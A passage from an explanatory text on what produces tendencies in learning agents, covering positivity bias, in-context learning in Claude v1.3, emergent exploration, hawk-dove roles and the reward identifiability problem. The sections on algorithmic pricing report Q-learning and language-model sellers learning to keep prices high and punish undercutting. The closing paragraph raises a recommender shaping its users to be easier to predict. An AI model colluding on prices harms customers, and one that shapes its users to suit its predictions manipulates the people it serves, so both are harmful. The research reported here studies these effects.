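An agent whose α₊ is larger than its α₋ has a *positivity bias*. If α₊ is three times α₋ and the agent keeps pulling lever B, its estimate of B averages 0.5 instead of 0. Delétang and colleagues built a similar asymmetry into their agents to give them a known attitude to risk, but such an asymmetry can also arise without a designer choosing it.

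It is harder to explain why a learning process would end up with such a distortion. *The role of beginner's luck in learning to prefer risky patches*, a study of house sparrows, calls the evolution of learning mechanisms that lead to poor choices a challenging problem. One answer is that a learning rule that does badly in one task can still do well in the tasks that shaped it.

*Evolving choice hysteresis in reinforcement learning* (Hoxha, Sperber and Palminteri, 2024) tested this with simulated evolution. Each agent made 160 choices between two options that paid +1 or −1. Its inherited settings included the two learning rates and a tendency to repeat or alternate choices regardless of their results. In each generation, the simulation removed the worst 5% of 1,000 agents and duplicated the best 5%. The table shows how often each tendency had evolved after 200 generations.

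| Task | Chance of winning with each option | Runs with positivity bias | Runs with choice repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 5% and 95% | 100% | 84% |
| Hard | 45% and 55% | 100% | 0% |
| Poor | 5% and 55% | 100% | 52% |
| Rich | 45% and 95% | 36% | 80% |
| Long (80 choices per pair of options) | 25% and 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Short (5 choices per pair of options) | 25% and 75% | 100% | 36% |
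| Options swap 31 times, at fixed intervals | Not stated | 0% | 0% |

The effect of richness follows from the update rule. In the poor task, an unbiased agent that sampled both options equally would value them at −0.9 and 0.1 on average, a gap of 1. Tripling the weight on good news widens the gap to about 1.3, which makes the better option easier to recognise. In the rich task, tripling the weight on good news narrows the gap from 1 to about 0.54, while tripling the weight on bad news widens it to 1.3. In both tasks, the agent benefits from giving more weight to the rarer result.

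This cannot be the only benefit, because at 25% and 75% the same positivity bias narrows the gap to 0.8, yet it still evolved in every run. Hoxha and colleagues suggest that the bias cancels out noise. An agent that has found the better option will sometimes lose with it, and a low α₋ stops the agent from switching after one unlucky result. When the options kept swapping, a loss could mean that the better option had changed, and agents evolved to learn more from losses and to alternate.

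Choice repetition evolved less consistently than positivity bias. It evolved when agents had time to find the better option and then stay with it, but in hard tasks agents tended to alternate between options. It also depended on the starting population. In the medium task, with winning chances of 25% and 75%, repetition evolved in every run that began with all settings at zero, but in none that began with a positivity bias. Positivity bias evolved from all five starting populations.

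The percentages for repetition are less certain than they look. Hoxha and colleagues report 100 runs per task, but every percentage is a multiple of 4, which suggests there were only 25. They also list the medium task three times, twice with repetition in 52% of runs and once with repetition in 36%. Differences of 16 percentage points between tasks may therefore be due to chance.

Positivity bias and choice repetition can look the same because both make an agent stay with an option after a loss. One way to tell them apart is to offer the agent two levers that always pay the same amount. Once the agent has learned both payouts, nothing surprises it, so a positivity bias gives it no reason to prefer either lever. A habit of repetition would still make it tend to stay with its last choice.

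### When the environment shapes the learner

These simulations complicate the check for an algorithm effect. Suppose an agent that evolved in the poor task, and gives good news three times the weight of bad, moves to the two levers. It may keep choosing B even if A always pays 0.4, because its average estimate of B is 0.5. Giving it equal learning rates would remove the preference, so an investigator could correctly conclude that the learning rule caused it. But the rule itself came from the earlier environment, and agents that evolved in a rich environment might have the opposite bias. To find this earlier cause, the investigator would have to change the environment in which the rule evolved.

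Training can shape a learning rule too. In *meta-reinforcement learning*, an agent trains on many short tasks until its network can learn a new task from the results it sees, without further changes to its weights. Large language models can do something similar, called *in-context learning*, when a prompt lists earlier choices and their results.

Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues tested in-context learning in Claude v1.3 (*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, 2024). The prompt described four casinos, each with two slot machines that paid 50 cents or nothing, and listed the results of earlier visits. They ran the 96-visit task 50 times and fitted learning rates to the model's choices. The average learning rate was 0.87 for results that were better than expected and 0.10 for results that were worse. People show the same bias, but less strongly.

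Two changes to the task altered the pattern:

- When the prompt also gave the result of the machine that Claude had not chosen, the bias reversed for that machine. Claude learned more from bad news about it than from good news.
- When the prompt said that someone else had played, Claude learned equally from good and bad results. In the same blocks, the learning rates for its own choices were 0.35 and 0.08.

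The model's weights were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the information and wording in the prompt. Calling Claude v1.3 generally optimistic would therefore be misleading. Its fitted bias favours machines it has chosen over machines it has rejected.

Schubert and colleagues then trained small transformer networks from scratch on similar tasks, with each machine's chance of winning drawn at random. These agents showed all three patterns and earned more than either Claude or people. So training to maximise reward on such tasks is enough to produce the asymmetry, which may even be useful there. This does not establish how Claude acquired the asymmetry; it might, for example, have learned it from human writing.

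A habit of repeating choices could also explain the learning rates. In the first task, the researchers compared a model of choice that had one learning rate with a model that had two, but neither included such a habit. It could make an agent appear to ignore bad news about its chosen machine. It could also explain why the asymmetry disappeared when someone else had played, since the agent then had no choice of its own to repeat. Schubert and colleagues acknowledge that some other process could account for the pattern. The test with two constant payouts would help settle this, and it would be worth running on current models too, since Claude v1.3 is several generations old.

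### Exploring without any reward

An algorithm can produce purposeful-looking behaviour even when the environment gives no reward. In *single-goal contrastive reinforcement learning* (SGCRL), the designer shows the agent one goal state, such as the far corner of a maze. The agent gets no reward for reaching the goal or making progress towards it, but it explores effectively until it finds it. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) investigates why.

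The algorithm represents each state by a vector, a list of numbers with a total length of 1. It also learns a vector for each action in each state, and adjusts it to match the vectors of states that the agent reaches afterwards. The agent then favours actions whose vectors are similar to the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under an assumption about how well these vectors match, the agent is maximising

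ψ(s₀)·ψ(g) + γψ(s₁)·ψ(g) + γ²ψ(s₂)·ψ(g) + …

where ψ(s) is the vector for a state, ψ(g) is the goal's vector, and the dot product measures their similarity. If the goal's vector is (1, 0), a state at (0.8, 0.6) has a similarity of 0.8 and a state at (0, 1) has a similarity of 0. The sum has the same form as an ordinary value function, with similarity to the goal in place of reward. Nobody wrote this reward into the task.

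At the start of training, all the vectors are nearly the same, so every state looks like the goal. As the agent visits states, the algorithm has to distinguish them. The part their vectors share doesn't help with this, and because each vector has a fixed length, that part shrinks as the differences grow. The visited states therefore become less similar to the goal, and the agent moves on to states it has not tried. Once it finds the goal, the states along the successful path become more similar to the goal, and the agent starts to follow that path reliably.

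Bastankhah and colleagues compare this with R-MAX, an older algorithm that treats every state as giving the maximum reward until experience shows otherwise. Like R-MAX, the bonus that corrects ε-greedy makes neglected options attractive.

The researchers tested their explanation by changing the vectors. In a maze of four rooms, they gave a patch of one room the same vector as the goal. The agent visited that room much more often, and often made a detour to the patch even when it went on to reach the real goal. When they gave every state in one room the opposite of the goal's vector, the agent avoided the room and found other routes. They also placed the agent near the goal partway through training. It headed for the nearest region whose vectors resembled the goal's, even when there was a shorter path to the goal itself. All three results fit the proposed reward better than a simple drive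 to reach the goal.

Neural networks often generalise in unexpected ways, so they could have caused the exploration. To test this, Bastankhah and colleagues replaced the network with a table that stored a separate vector for each state, and updated the vectors with the same learning rule. They tried this version on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three positions without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The agent still explored and solved the puzzle. Before it reached the goal, the states it visited most became the least similar to the goal, and afterwards this relationship reversed.

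The researchers then removed the vectors as well and stored a separate similarity score for every pair of states. This agent needed about 100 times as many samples, probably because changing a state's vector alters its similarity to every other state, including a goal the agent has never reached, whereas changing one score does not affect the others. The efficient exploration therefore depends on the compact vectors as well as the learning rule.

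The researchers gave the table version one advantage by telling it where each action would lead, which the standard algorithm has to learn. Neural networks still help in large or continuous environments. When the agent rules out one unsuccessful path, a network lowers the similarity of nearby states too, so the agent does not have to visit them all.

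## Tendencies that arise between agents

When two agents learn together, each is part of the other's environment, and that part keeps changing as they learn. Two agents with the same algorithm, the same reward and mirror-image starting positions can learn different behaviour, because the best behaviour for one depends on what the other has already learned. An investigator who tested only one of them might mistake it for an inherently bold or timid agent.

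### Two agents that must cross paths

Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025) trained two agents on a 64-by-64 grid in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*. Each agent starts at one edge and has to reach the opposite one. It gets a reward for arriving, a large penalty for hitting the other agent or leaving the grid on the wrong side, and a small penalty for every frame it takes. Each agent sees recent images of both agents' positions and of its target edge, and learns with its own deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning.

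In one layout the agents start face to face, and in the other their paths cross at right angles. Although both layouts are symmetric, one agent in each pair learned to go straight to its target and left its partner to avoid the collision. The partner learned to step aside first in the face-to-face layout, and to wait for the other agent to pass in the crossing layout.

Reddi and Vinnicombe explain this by the order of the rewards. Going straight past an agent that gives way earns the most, avoiding the other agent earns less, and colliding earns the least. The table uses illustrative values of 10, 8 and −50.

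| | B goes straight | B avoids |
|---|---|---|
| A goes straight | A −50, B −50 | A 10, B 8 |
| A avoids | A 8, B 10 | A 8, B 8 |

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If A goes straight and B avoids, A would lose 2 by avoiding and B would lose 58 by going straight, so this is an equilibrium. The reverse, with B going straight and A avoiding, is also an equilibrium. If both agents avoid and share the loss, they are not in equilibrium, because either could gain 2 by going straight.

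In another equilibrium, each agent goes straight at random with the same probability q. Going straight then earns an average of 10(1 − q) − 50q, or 10 − 60q. At q = 1/30, this equals the 8 from avoiding, and the agents collide about once in 900 crossings. But learning is unlikely to settle there. If A goes straight slightly more often, say one time in 20, going straight earns B an average of only 7, so B should always avoid. A can then earn 10 by going straight every time. A small difference between the agents therefore tends to grow until they have separate roles.

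Reddi and Vinnicombe compare this with Hawks and Doves, a 1973 model of animal conflict, and describe the agent that goes straight as aggressive. However, this agent runs little risk if its partner always gives way, so we can't infer its attitude to risk from its role.

### Which agent gets which role

The rewards explain why roles form, but not which agent takes which role. According to Reddi and Vinnicombe, the agent that happens to reach its target first then perfects a straight route, and the other learns to work around it. Their explanation is plausible, but they do not state how many training runs they did or how often each agent took each role.

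An investigator could check the explanation by repeating the training with many random seeds. If chance alone assigns the roles, each agent should go straight in about half of the runs. A very uneven split would suggest a hidden asymmetry, such as a program that always moves agent A first. The investigator could also train one agent alone beforehand. If the first agent to succeed takes the straight role, the pretrained agent should nearly always go straight.

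Swapping the starting positions in half of the new runs would show whether going straight depends on the agent or on where it starts. If whichever agent starts on the left usually goes straight, the layout is not as symmetric as it looks.

An investigator can test what trained agents have learned by pairing agents from separate runs with learning switched off. Two agents that went straight with their original partners should collide, unless at least one has learned to react to an oncoming agent. Two that learned to wait at a crossing might both stand still, a deadlock that would not have occurred with their original partners. The paired agents must have been trained from different starting edges so that each can start from its usual one, since an agent in an unfamiliar position may fail for reasons unrelated to its role.

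If the agents took turns, as some agents did in Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla's study, each would average 9 in the example. But the crossing agents see only recent frames, so they probably have no record of who gave way last time.

### Sellers that learn to keep prices high

Agents can also develop a joint tendency that benefits both of them at someone else's expense. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market with two sellers whose products are similar but not identical. Each unit costs 1 to make. In every period both sellers set a price at the same time, and seller 1's share of the customers is

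q₁ = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / [e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1]

where p₁ and p₂ are the prices and the final 1 represents customers who buy nothing. Seller 1's reward is its profit, (p₁ − 1)q₁.

If both sellers charge the competitive price, about 1.47, each earns a profit of about 0.22 per period, and neither can earn more in that period by changing its price alone. If both charge the monopoly price, about 1.92, each earns 0.34. But a seller that maximized only its current profit would then undercut the other, since cutting its price to about 1.66 would raise its profit to 0.41 for one period and reduce the other's to 0.20.

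Calvano and colleagues' two sellers each learned with Q-learning. Each seller chose from 15 prices and stored a separate set of estimates for each of the 225 pairs of prices the two sellers could have charged in the previous period. The discount factor was 0.95, and the sellers explored less over time. A session normally ended when neither seller's policy had changed for 100,000 periods. Over 1,000 sessions with one choice of learning settings, the sellers' profits ended on average 85% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, although the sellers could not communicate and nobody had told them to cooperate.

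Pricing patterns varied widely between sessions. The two sellers had the same costs, demand and algorithm, but they charged the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In another 37%, each charged a constant price but the two prices differed, and in the rest, prices cycled. As with the crossing agents, the set-up makes the general outcome likely, but the details depend on how each run unfolds.

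### Forcing one seller to undercut

High prices alone do not show why the sellers avoid undercutting each other. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until prices had settled, then forced one seller to cut its price for one period to the level that would earn it the most in that period. The other seller followed its learned policy throughout, and the forced seller returned to its own policy afterwards.

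The other seller usually responded to the undercut by lowering its own price. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, it dropped to about 1.54. Both prices then rose back to their old level, in most cases within five to seven periods. The undercut was unprofitable in more than 95% of sessions, because the profit lost while prices were low exceeded the initial gain. Calvano and colleagues conclude that the sellers had learned to punish undercutting.

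Two control experiments support these findings. When the discount factor was 0.35, so that later punishment mattered little, the sellers kept only 16% of the possible extra profit. Sellers with no memory of past prices also earned little more than the competitive profit, because they could not punish an undercut. Some of the remaining gain comes from the price list, since rounding the competitive price up to the next available one is enough to produce a gain of 12%.

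Calvano and colleagues also point out that after a small forced cut, both sellers lowered their prices by more than the cut. They argue that this would be hard to explain if the prices were just drifting back to a resting point. This is weaker evidence, because they also found that, averaged over sessions, the learned policies gave fairly competitive prices almost everywhere away from the settled prices. A small change could therefore lead to a large drop, whether or not the drop serves to deter anything.

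### Punishment or incomplete learning

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two explanations for high prices. In *genuine collusion*, sellers keep prices high because rivals would punish them for undercutting. In *spurious collusion*, undercutting would be profitable, but the sellers have failed to discover this. Customers pay too much in either case, but genuine collusion is a response to an incentive that the other seller creates, while spurious collusion is an algorithm effect.

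Spurious collusion does occur. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes found high prices among sellers that had no memory or cared only about the current period. Calvano and colleagues (2023) traced this result to the way those sellers explored. In their market, the cheaper seller gets every customer, the cost is 1 and the maximum price is 2. Sellers without memory that explored at random nearly always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Prices ended much higher among sellers that started with unrealistically high estimates of what each price would earn, and that explored only because each disappointing result lowered the estimate for the price they had just tried.

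When sellers in the same market explored randomly and remembered past prices, they charged high prices only if the discount factor was high, as the punishment explanation predicts. But even random exploration has to stop eventually, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) finds mathematically that, in Q-learning with limited experimentation, high prices can become an absorbing state once experimentation ends.

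Critics have also questioned the forced-undercut test. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that an unexpected price rise also sets off a price war, even though it gives the other seller more customers. Some pairs of agents settled on an outcome worse than the competitive one and punished departures from it. Calvano and colleagues reply that a genuine punishment rule can respond to rises as well as cuts. For example, a seller following a *grim trigger* switches permanently to the competitive price after any departure from the agreed one. Calvano's group still calls the response to price rises puzzling.

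Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the original experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and examined the policies with learning switched off. Forcing one seller to undercut the other made the other lower its price in 1,013 pairs and was unprofitable in 92% of them. On average, the seller that undercut gained 0.035 in the first period and lost 0.208 afterwards. Forcing one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level also made the other cut its price in 960 pairs.

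The return to high prices was uninformative. In 914 pairs, the sellers ended up at the same prices, or in the same cycle of prices, from all 225 possible starting points, so they would have returned there after any disturbance. Calvano and colleagues had reported the same property in 92% of their sessions, but took it as evidence that the sellers resume cooperation after a punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also tested pairs with random numbers in their tables, and even these returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time. Trained pairs returned more often and nearly three times as fast.

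### The best possible deviation

The most important disagreement is whether a seller could profit from a cleverer deviation than a single price cut. Because each trained seller's policy is a fixed table, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso could treat it as part of the environment and solve the Bellman equation for its partner's best policy. On average, that policy earned 17.5% more than the one the partner had learned. A seller might, for example, undercut its rival, choose the prices that bring the rival's price back up fastest, and undercut again. Only one pair in 1,024 had no seller that could improve on its own policy.

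This seems to contradict the original study. Calvano and colleagues reported that in about half of their sessions both sellers were responding optimally to each other at the prices they reached, and that the average loss from not responding optimally was 0.2%. They concluded that even a very clever opponent could hardly exploit the trained sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso believe that the earlier calculation covered only one-step changes, after which the seller returns to its learned policy. If so, both results can be right, because a longer plan can be profitable even when each single change is not. Training may also explain some of the gap. In five pairs trained with the original stopping rule, the best policy gained 10.4% instead of 17.5%. Running the newer calculation on policies from the original code would show how much of the disagreement remains.

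A very simple rule can deter undercutting. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025) reports that the most successful Q-learning sellers in a simplified market learned *win-stay lose-shift*, a rule that keeps an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. When there are only two prices, sellers using this rule charge the high price if their last prices matched and the low price otherwise. If one seller undercuts, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high one.

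Suppose the two prices are the competitive and monopoly prices from the market above. Undercutting raises profit from 0.34 to about 0.37 for one period, but profit falls to 0.22 in the next. Undercutting every second period averages about 0.30, so it also earns less than keeping the monopoly price. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) also describes a Q-learning algorithm that arrives at a one-period punishment rule. Q-learning can therefore produce genuine collusion in small markets. With 15 prices, it seems to learn policies that make a brief undercut unprofitable but to miss more profitable deviations.

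### Pairing sellers from separate runs

The pairing test suggested for the crossing agents has already been run on sellers. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched sellers from separate runs and measured the average price on a scale from 0, the competitive level, to 1, the monopoly level. It fell from 0.67 for the original pairs to 0.13 for the new ones. In an earlier test, Calvano and colleagues let the newly paired sellers keep learning, and the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20% before it recovered.

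The studies agree more closely than these figures suggest. If both sellers charge the average price, then under the demand formula 0.67 corresponds to a profit gain of about 87% and 0.13 to about 22%. Coordination is therefore largely specific to the pair that learned it, although Calvano and colleagues found that new pairs relearned it in less than a tenth of the original time.

A fall in price could still involve punishment, since two sellers that each enforce a different price might keep punishing each other. But sellers that had learned the same price did no better when paired. Two sellers that both repeat this price would keep charging it if they started there, so the failure must come from how they respond to other prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that exploration fades before the sellers have learned much about prices they rarely visit.

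The trained sellers also faced a scripted rival that played grim trigger, which means it kept its price high until a seller undercut it and then kept it low for good. Within four periods, 77% of the sellers had undercut it. This shows that the sellers' restraint does not carry over to a punisher they had never trained against.

### Other algorithms and language models

*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) notes that most of these experiments use Q-learning, and that there is no evidence that real sellers use it widely. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) paired seven other learning algorithms in a market where the cheaper seller gets every customer. After ten million periods, prices were competitive in 25 of the 28 pairings, but two copies of the UCB algorithm kept prices near the maximum. UCB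 gives a bonus to options it has rarely tried, much like the bonus that repaired ε-greedy in Haupt and Narayanan's study. Each copy learned only from its own profits, so it could not distinguish being undercut by its rival from any other cause of a bad result.

The prices that agents reach depend on the market as well as the algorithm. Bichler and colleagues found that agents using PPO, a common deep-learning method, moved towards competitive prices, but *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) found that PPO agents could reach high prices in a different simulation.

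Q-learning sellers need hundreds of thousands of periods to settle, but language models can set prices without any training in the market. Bichler and colleagues compared two ways of using them. In one, the model receives the full recent history, including the rival's prices, and sets a single price every period. Two such sellers kept prices high, even in the market where most standard algorithms ended up at competitive prices. In the other, the model receives a summary of its own past profits and, every 25 periods, outputs probabilities from which a program draws the prices. Two of these sellers moved towards the competitive price.

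In mixed pairs, one model sometimes set a high price and the other learned to stay just below it. The first then occasionally lowered its price to win back customers, or reset it to the maximum. Both could keep their prices above cost this way without settling on a price. Forcing one model to undercut the other once would reveal little about such a pair, because undercutting is already part of its normal behaviour.

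Bichler and colleagues write that a language model may choose not to undercut a rival, even when doing so would be profitable, because it expects the rival's future prices to fall. This would be closer to genuine collusion than anything in the Q-learning tables, but the model's stated reasons may not determine its price. Forcing a price rise as well as a cut would test the claim, since a seller guarding against undercutting has no reason to retaliate against a rise.

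The comparison also changes several things at once, including the model's inputs, how often it acts and whether it gives a price or a set of probabilities. To find out which of these keeps prices high, an investigator could start with the sellers that set a single price and hide only the rival's prices from them.

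## Changing the environment and training again

Changing one feature of the environment at a time also works for agents that learn by training, but it requires a retraining test, which compares new agents trained in the changed environment with agents trained in the original one.

### Designing the comparison

In the earlier game of ten pulls, lever A always gives a reward of 1, lever B gives 2 or 0 with equal chance, and a reward of 0 ends the episode. Agents trained on this game stick to A, and the investigator suspects that the ending rule is the cause. The simplest test is to remove that rule and train again with the same rewards, so that both levers still average 1 per pull.

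However, removing the rule also makes episodes longer. An agent that always pulls B lasts about two pulls with the rule and ten without it, so the new agents get much more practice with B in the same number of episodes. Training both groups for the same number of pulls partly solves this. A better control keeps the endings but makes them unrelated to the lever. For example, every pull could have a 25% chance of ending the episode, the rate under the original rule for an agent that pulls both levers equally often. If V is the value of the remaining pulls, each lever is then worth 1 + 0.75V. Prasad's shuffled "anxiety" penalty worked on the same principle.

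Removing the incentive makes the two levers equally valuable, so almost anything could determine which one an agent chooses. Reversing the incentive gives a clearer prediction. If half of all pulls of A end the episode and no pull of B does, A is worth 1 + ½V and B is worth 1 + V, where V is the value of continuing the episode. Agents that were responding to the ending rule should now choose B.

The investigator can also vary the strength of the rule. Suppose a payout of 0 ends the episode with probability d, and an agent has to keep to one lever for the whole episode. Always pulling B then earns, on average,

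(1 − (1 − d/2)¹⁰) / (d/2)

Dividing this by ten gives the payout per pull at which A would be as good as B. The risk premium is B's average of 1 minus that payout.

| Chance that a payout of 0 ends the episode | Average total from B | Payout from A that is equally good | Predicted premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 8.0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.25 | 5.9 | 0.59 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
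| 1 | 2.0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

If the rule causes the caution, the premiums of trained agents should rise in the same order. A premium well above zero at d = 0 points to a second cause. Choices between levers with equal averages would not show the gradual change, because A is the better lever whenever d is above 0, so the investigator has to measure premiums.

### How many training runs

Each training run provides one observation, so each condition needs many runs with different random seeds. Suppose an investigator trains three agents with the ending rule and three without it, and every agent in the first group is more cautious than every agent in the second. There are 20 ways to assign six agents to the two groups, three to each, and two of them put the three most cautious agents together. If the rule made no difference, a separation this complete, in one direction or the other, would occur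 10% of the time. With five agents per group, the figure falls to 2 in 252, or 0.8%.

Detecting a partial effect requires larger groups. If the rule raises the share of cautious agents from 50% to 80%, the investigator needs about 40 agents in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance threshold.

The investigator should also plot one point per agent and compare the whole distributions, because an average can hide a split into two groups, as it may have in Prasad's "anxiety" results.

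### Why one environment is not enough

An agent's behaviour in one environment is not enough to identify its cause, because different reward functions can produce the same behaviour. For example, an agent might choose at each step whether to be in the left or right room next. The table gives two possible reward functions for this agent.

| Move | Reward X | Reward Y |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the left room | 0 | 0 |
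| Go from left to right | 1 | −0.8 |
| Stay in the right room | 1 | 1.2 |
| Go from right to left | 0 | 2 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the best policy under both rewards is always to choose the right room. Under X, the agent receives 1 for every such choice. Under Y, it loses 0.8 on entering the room and then receives 1.2 per step. The agent's mistakes would also look the same under both rewards, because a single wrong choice lowers its discounted total by exactly 1 in either room.

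At γ = 0.25, an agent with reward X still chooses the right room, but an agent with reward Y stays in the left room, because entering the right room carries a penalty of 0.8 and the most it can earn on the next step is 2, which is worth only 0.5 after discounting. Changing the environment can also distinguish the two rewards. If a draught blows the agent back to the left room after every step, an agent with X keeps choosing the right room, while an agent with Y stays in the left room because it would take the 0.8 penalty each time and gain nothing.

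*Inverse reinforcement learning* means working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that this problem generally has many solutions, as *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) recounts. A reward of 0 for everything is always one of them, since it makes every policy optimal. Ng and Russell's method picks the reward that most clearly separates the observed policy from the alternatives, but that reward may not be the true one.

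Cao and colleagues describe exactly how much remains unknown. They consider agents that choose better actions more often but keep some randomness, whose strength is λ. If π(a | s) is the observed probability of action a in state s, then for any function v there is exactly one reward that produces the observed policy and has v as its value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

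The behaviour does not determine v, so its value in each state can be chosen freely. Rewards X and Y differ in this way, with value functions that agree in the left room and differ by 2 in the right one.

Cao and colleagues prove that a second agent with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment can remove this freedom, except that a constant could still be added to every reward. The two settings must differ enough to meet a mathematical condition. For instance, if an agent's actions never affect which state comes next, a bonus for being in a particular state cannot influence its choices at any discount factor, so its behaviour cannot reveal the bonus. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise finds that changing the discount factor alone is enough only under a further condition.

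In a numerical test with ten states and five actions, Cao and colleagues tried to recover a random reward from its optimal policy at γ = 0.95. From six starting points, their method reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly but found the wrong reward. When they added the optimal policy for γ = 0.25, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant, with some numerical error.

An investigator who can choose the environments can learn more about an agent's reward than one who must use whichever second environment is available. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse an observer who picks a sequence of environments and sees the agent's optimal policy in each. Every policy adds linear constraints that the true reward must satisfy. According to Cao and colleagues, observing an agent in suitable environments can determine a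 reward that depends only on the state, up to scale and a constant.

These theorems assume that each agent behaves optimally in its own environment, apart from the randomness that Cao and colleagues allow for. The investigator therefore has to train a new agent in the second environment, since the old one may repeat what it learned in the first. The theorems also do not cover tendencies such as ε-greedy's drift towards lever A, because an agent with that tendency is not maximising any reward that the investigator could recover.

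### Agents raised with and without companions

In *Development of collective behavior in newborn artificial agents* (2021), Lee, Wood and Wood used a retraining test to study why simulated animals form groups. Their agents had bodies modelled on newborn birds and saw the world through a small camera image. Each agent had a network that predicted what it would see next, and the agent's only reward was the size of the prediction error, minus a small penalty for moving. The agents were programmed to be curious, but the reward had no term for other agents. Lee and colleagues expected them to seek each other out because other agents were the least predictable things in the environment.

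To measure grouping, the researchers divided the average distance between each agent and its nearest neighbour by the distance expected for randomly placed agents. A value near 1 means no grouping, and lower values mean tighter groups. Ten agents raised together in a plain white room for 1,000 episodes scored 0.22 when tested with learning switched off.

For the main comparison, Lee and colleagues raised ten agents together in a fenced field with grass and trees, and another ten each on its own. They then tested each set as a group. The agents raised together scored 0.40, and those raised alone scored 1.19. Agents moving at random scored about 0.96, so the agents raised alone were somewhat more spread out than agents moving at random.

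The reported statistics make this evidence look stronger than it is. The p-value for the difference is below 10⁻²⁸, but the calculation appears to count 30 test episodes from each condition as independent observations. The ten agents raised together amount to one training run, because they learned in each other's company. The test shows that these agents reliably differed from those raised alone, but not how another group would turn out.

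A further experiment gives better evidence that the grouping is repeatable. Lee and colleagues raised sets of agents with different network sizes, image resolutions and strengths of curiosity, and every set formed groups except the one with the weakest curiosity. Weak curiosity may remove the attraction to companions, or it may be too weak to outweigh the penalty for moving, in which case the agents would have learned little about anything. Reducing the movement penalty by the same factor as the curiosity would distinguish these explanations.

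Raising an agent alone removes both its companions and the main source of unpredictable movement. The investigator would therefore want a control in which agents grow up with something that moves unpredictably but is not a companion. Lee and colleagues did something similar in their last experiment, where each agent grew up with an object that wandered at random. Given a choice between that object and one of a new colour or shape, the agents spent more time near the familiar object. The attraction therefore does not depend on the companion being another agent. It may depend on when learning stops, however, since Lee and colleagues note that agents that kept learning would go on looking for unpredictable experiences.

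### An environment that anticipates the agent

The main comparison has companions either present or absent, so it cannot show a graded response. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) tested a suspected cause of risk attitudes at several strengths. Its agents chose between two urns of ten marbles and could see the contents of both. One urn held marbles of a single colour and the other a random mixture. A green marble gave a reward of 1, a white one 0 and a red one −1.

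The researchers left these rewards alone and changed how the environment drew the marble. It used the agent's own estimate of what each outcome was worth, and multiplied the probability of an outcome o by

e^(βV(o))

where V(o) is the agent's estimate and β sets the strength of the effect. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. With a positive β, the environment favours the outcomes that the agent values, as though a helper had anticipated its plans. With a negative β, the environment works against the agent, and with β = 0 the draw is fair.

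Suppose the mixed urn holds five green and five red marbles, and the agent values each marble at its reward. A fair draw averages 0. At β = −0.5, the chance of a green marble falls to about 27% and the average to −0.46. At β = 0.5, they rise to 73% and 0.46. An urn of white marbles averages 0 whatever β is, because every draw gives the same result. The distortion therefore grows with how much an urn's outcomes vary. Grau-Moya and colleagues show that the agent's value for an option is approximately its fair average plus β times its variance.

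After training the agents, the researchers offered them a choice between an urn of white marbles and each of the 66 possible mixtures. Agents trained at β = −1 chose the white urn most of the time. Those trained at higher β took more risks, especially when the mixture was highly variable. In a second version, the agents could not see the contents and had to learn about them over 20 draws. Agents trained at higher β again took more risks.

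Caution did not reduce these agents' reward during training. At β = −0.5, the urn with five green and five red marbles averaged −0.46, so a risk-neutral agent would avoid it too. The trained agents' caution reduces their reward only when the draw is fair. An observer who saw only the final test could easily conclude that someone had programmed the agents to dislike variance.

The agents trained with a fair draw were nearly, but not completely, risk-neutral. Grau-Moya and colleagues suggest the learning algorithm may be responsible, but did not investigate. As with Delétang and colleagues' agents, these agents are the right baseline for judging the effect of β. Each condition had only five training runs, and the published choice patterns average over them, so it is hard to tell how much individual agents differed.

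Grau-Moya and colleagues also gave agents good or bad experiences with unfamiliar options. Twenty networks first learned the value of green, white and red marbles. Another network then learned to choose between urns using only the average and the spread of the twenty networks' estimates. During this second stage, some urns contained blue marbles, which the twenty networks had never seen and therefore disagreed about. When blue marbles gave a negative reward, the agent later avoided urns with yellow marbles, which were new to all the networks. When blue marbles gave a positive reward, the agent sought out the yellow ones. The agent's caution therefore came from the rewards that had accompanied uncertainty in training.

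### Incentives that only some training set-ups reveal

An incentive in the environment may not affect the agent until someone changes how the agent learns. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *hidden* if the learner behaves as though it did not exist, and *revealed* if the learner would act on it given enough training. Their paper is about systems that can improve their results by changing their own future inputs. For example, a news recommender could make its users easier to predict instead of getting better at predicting them.

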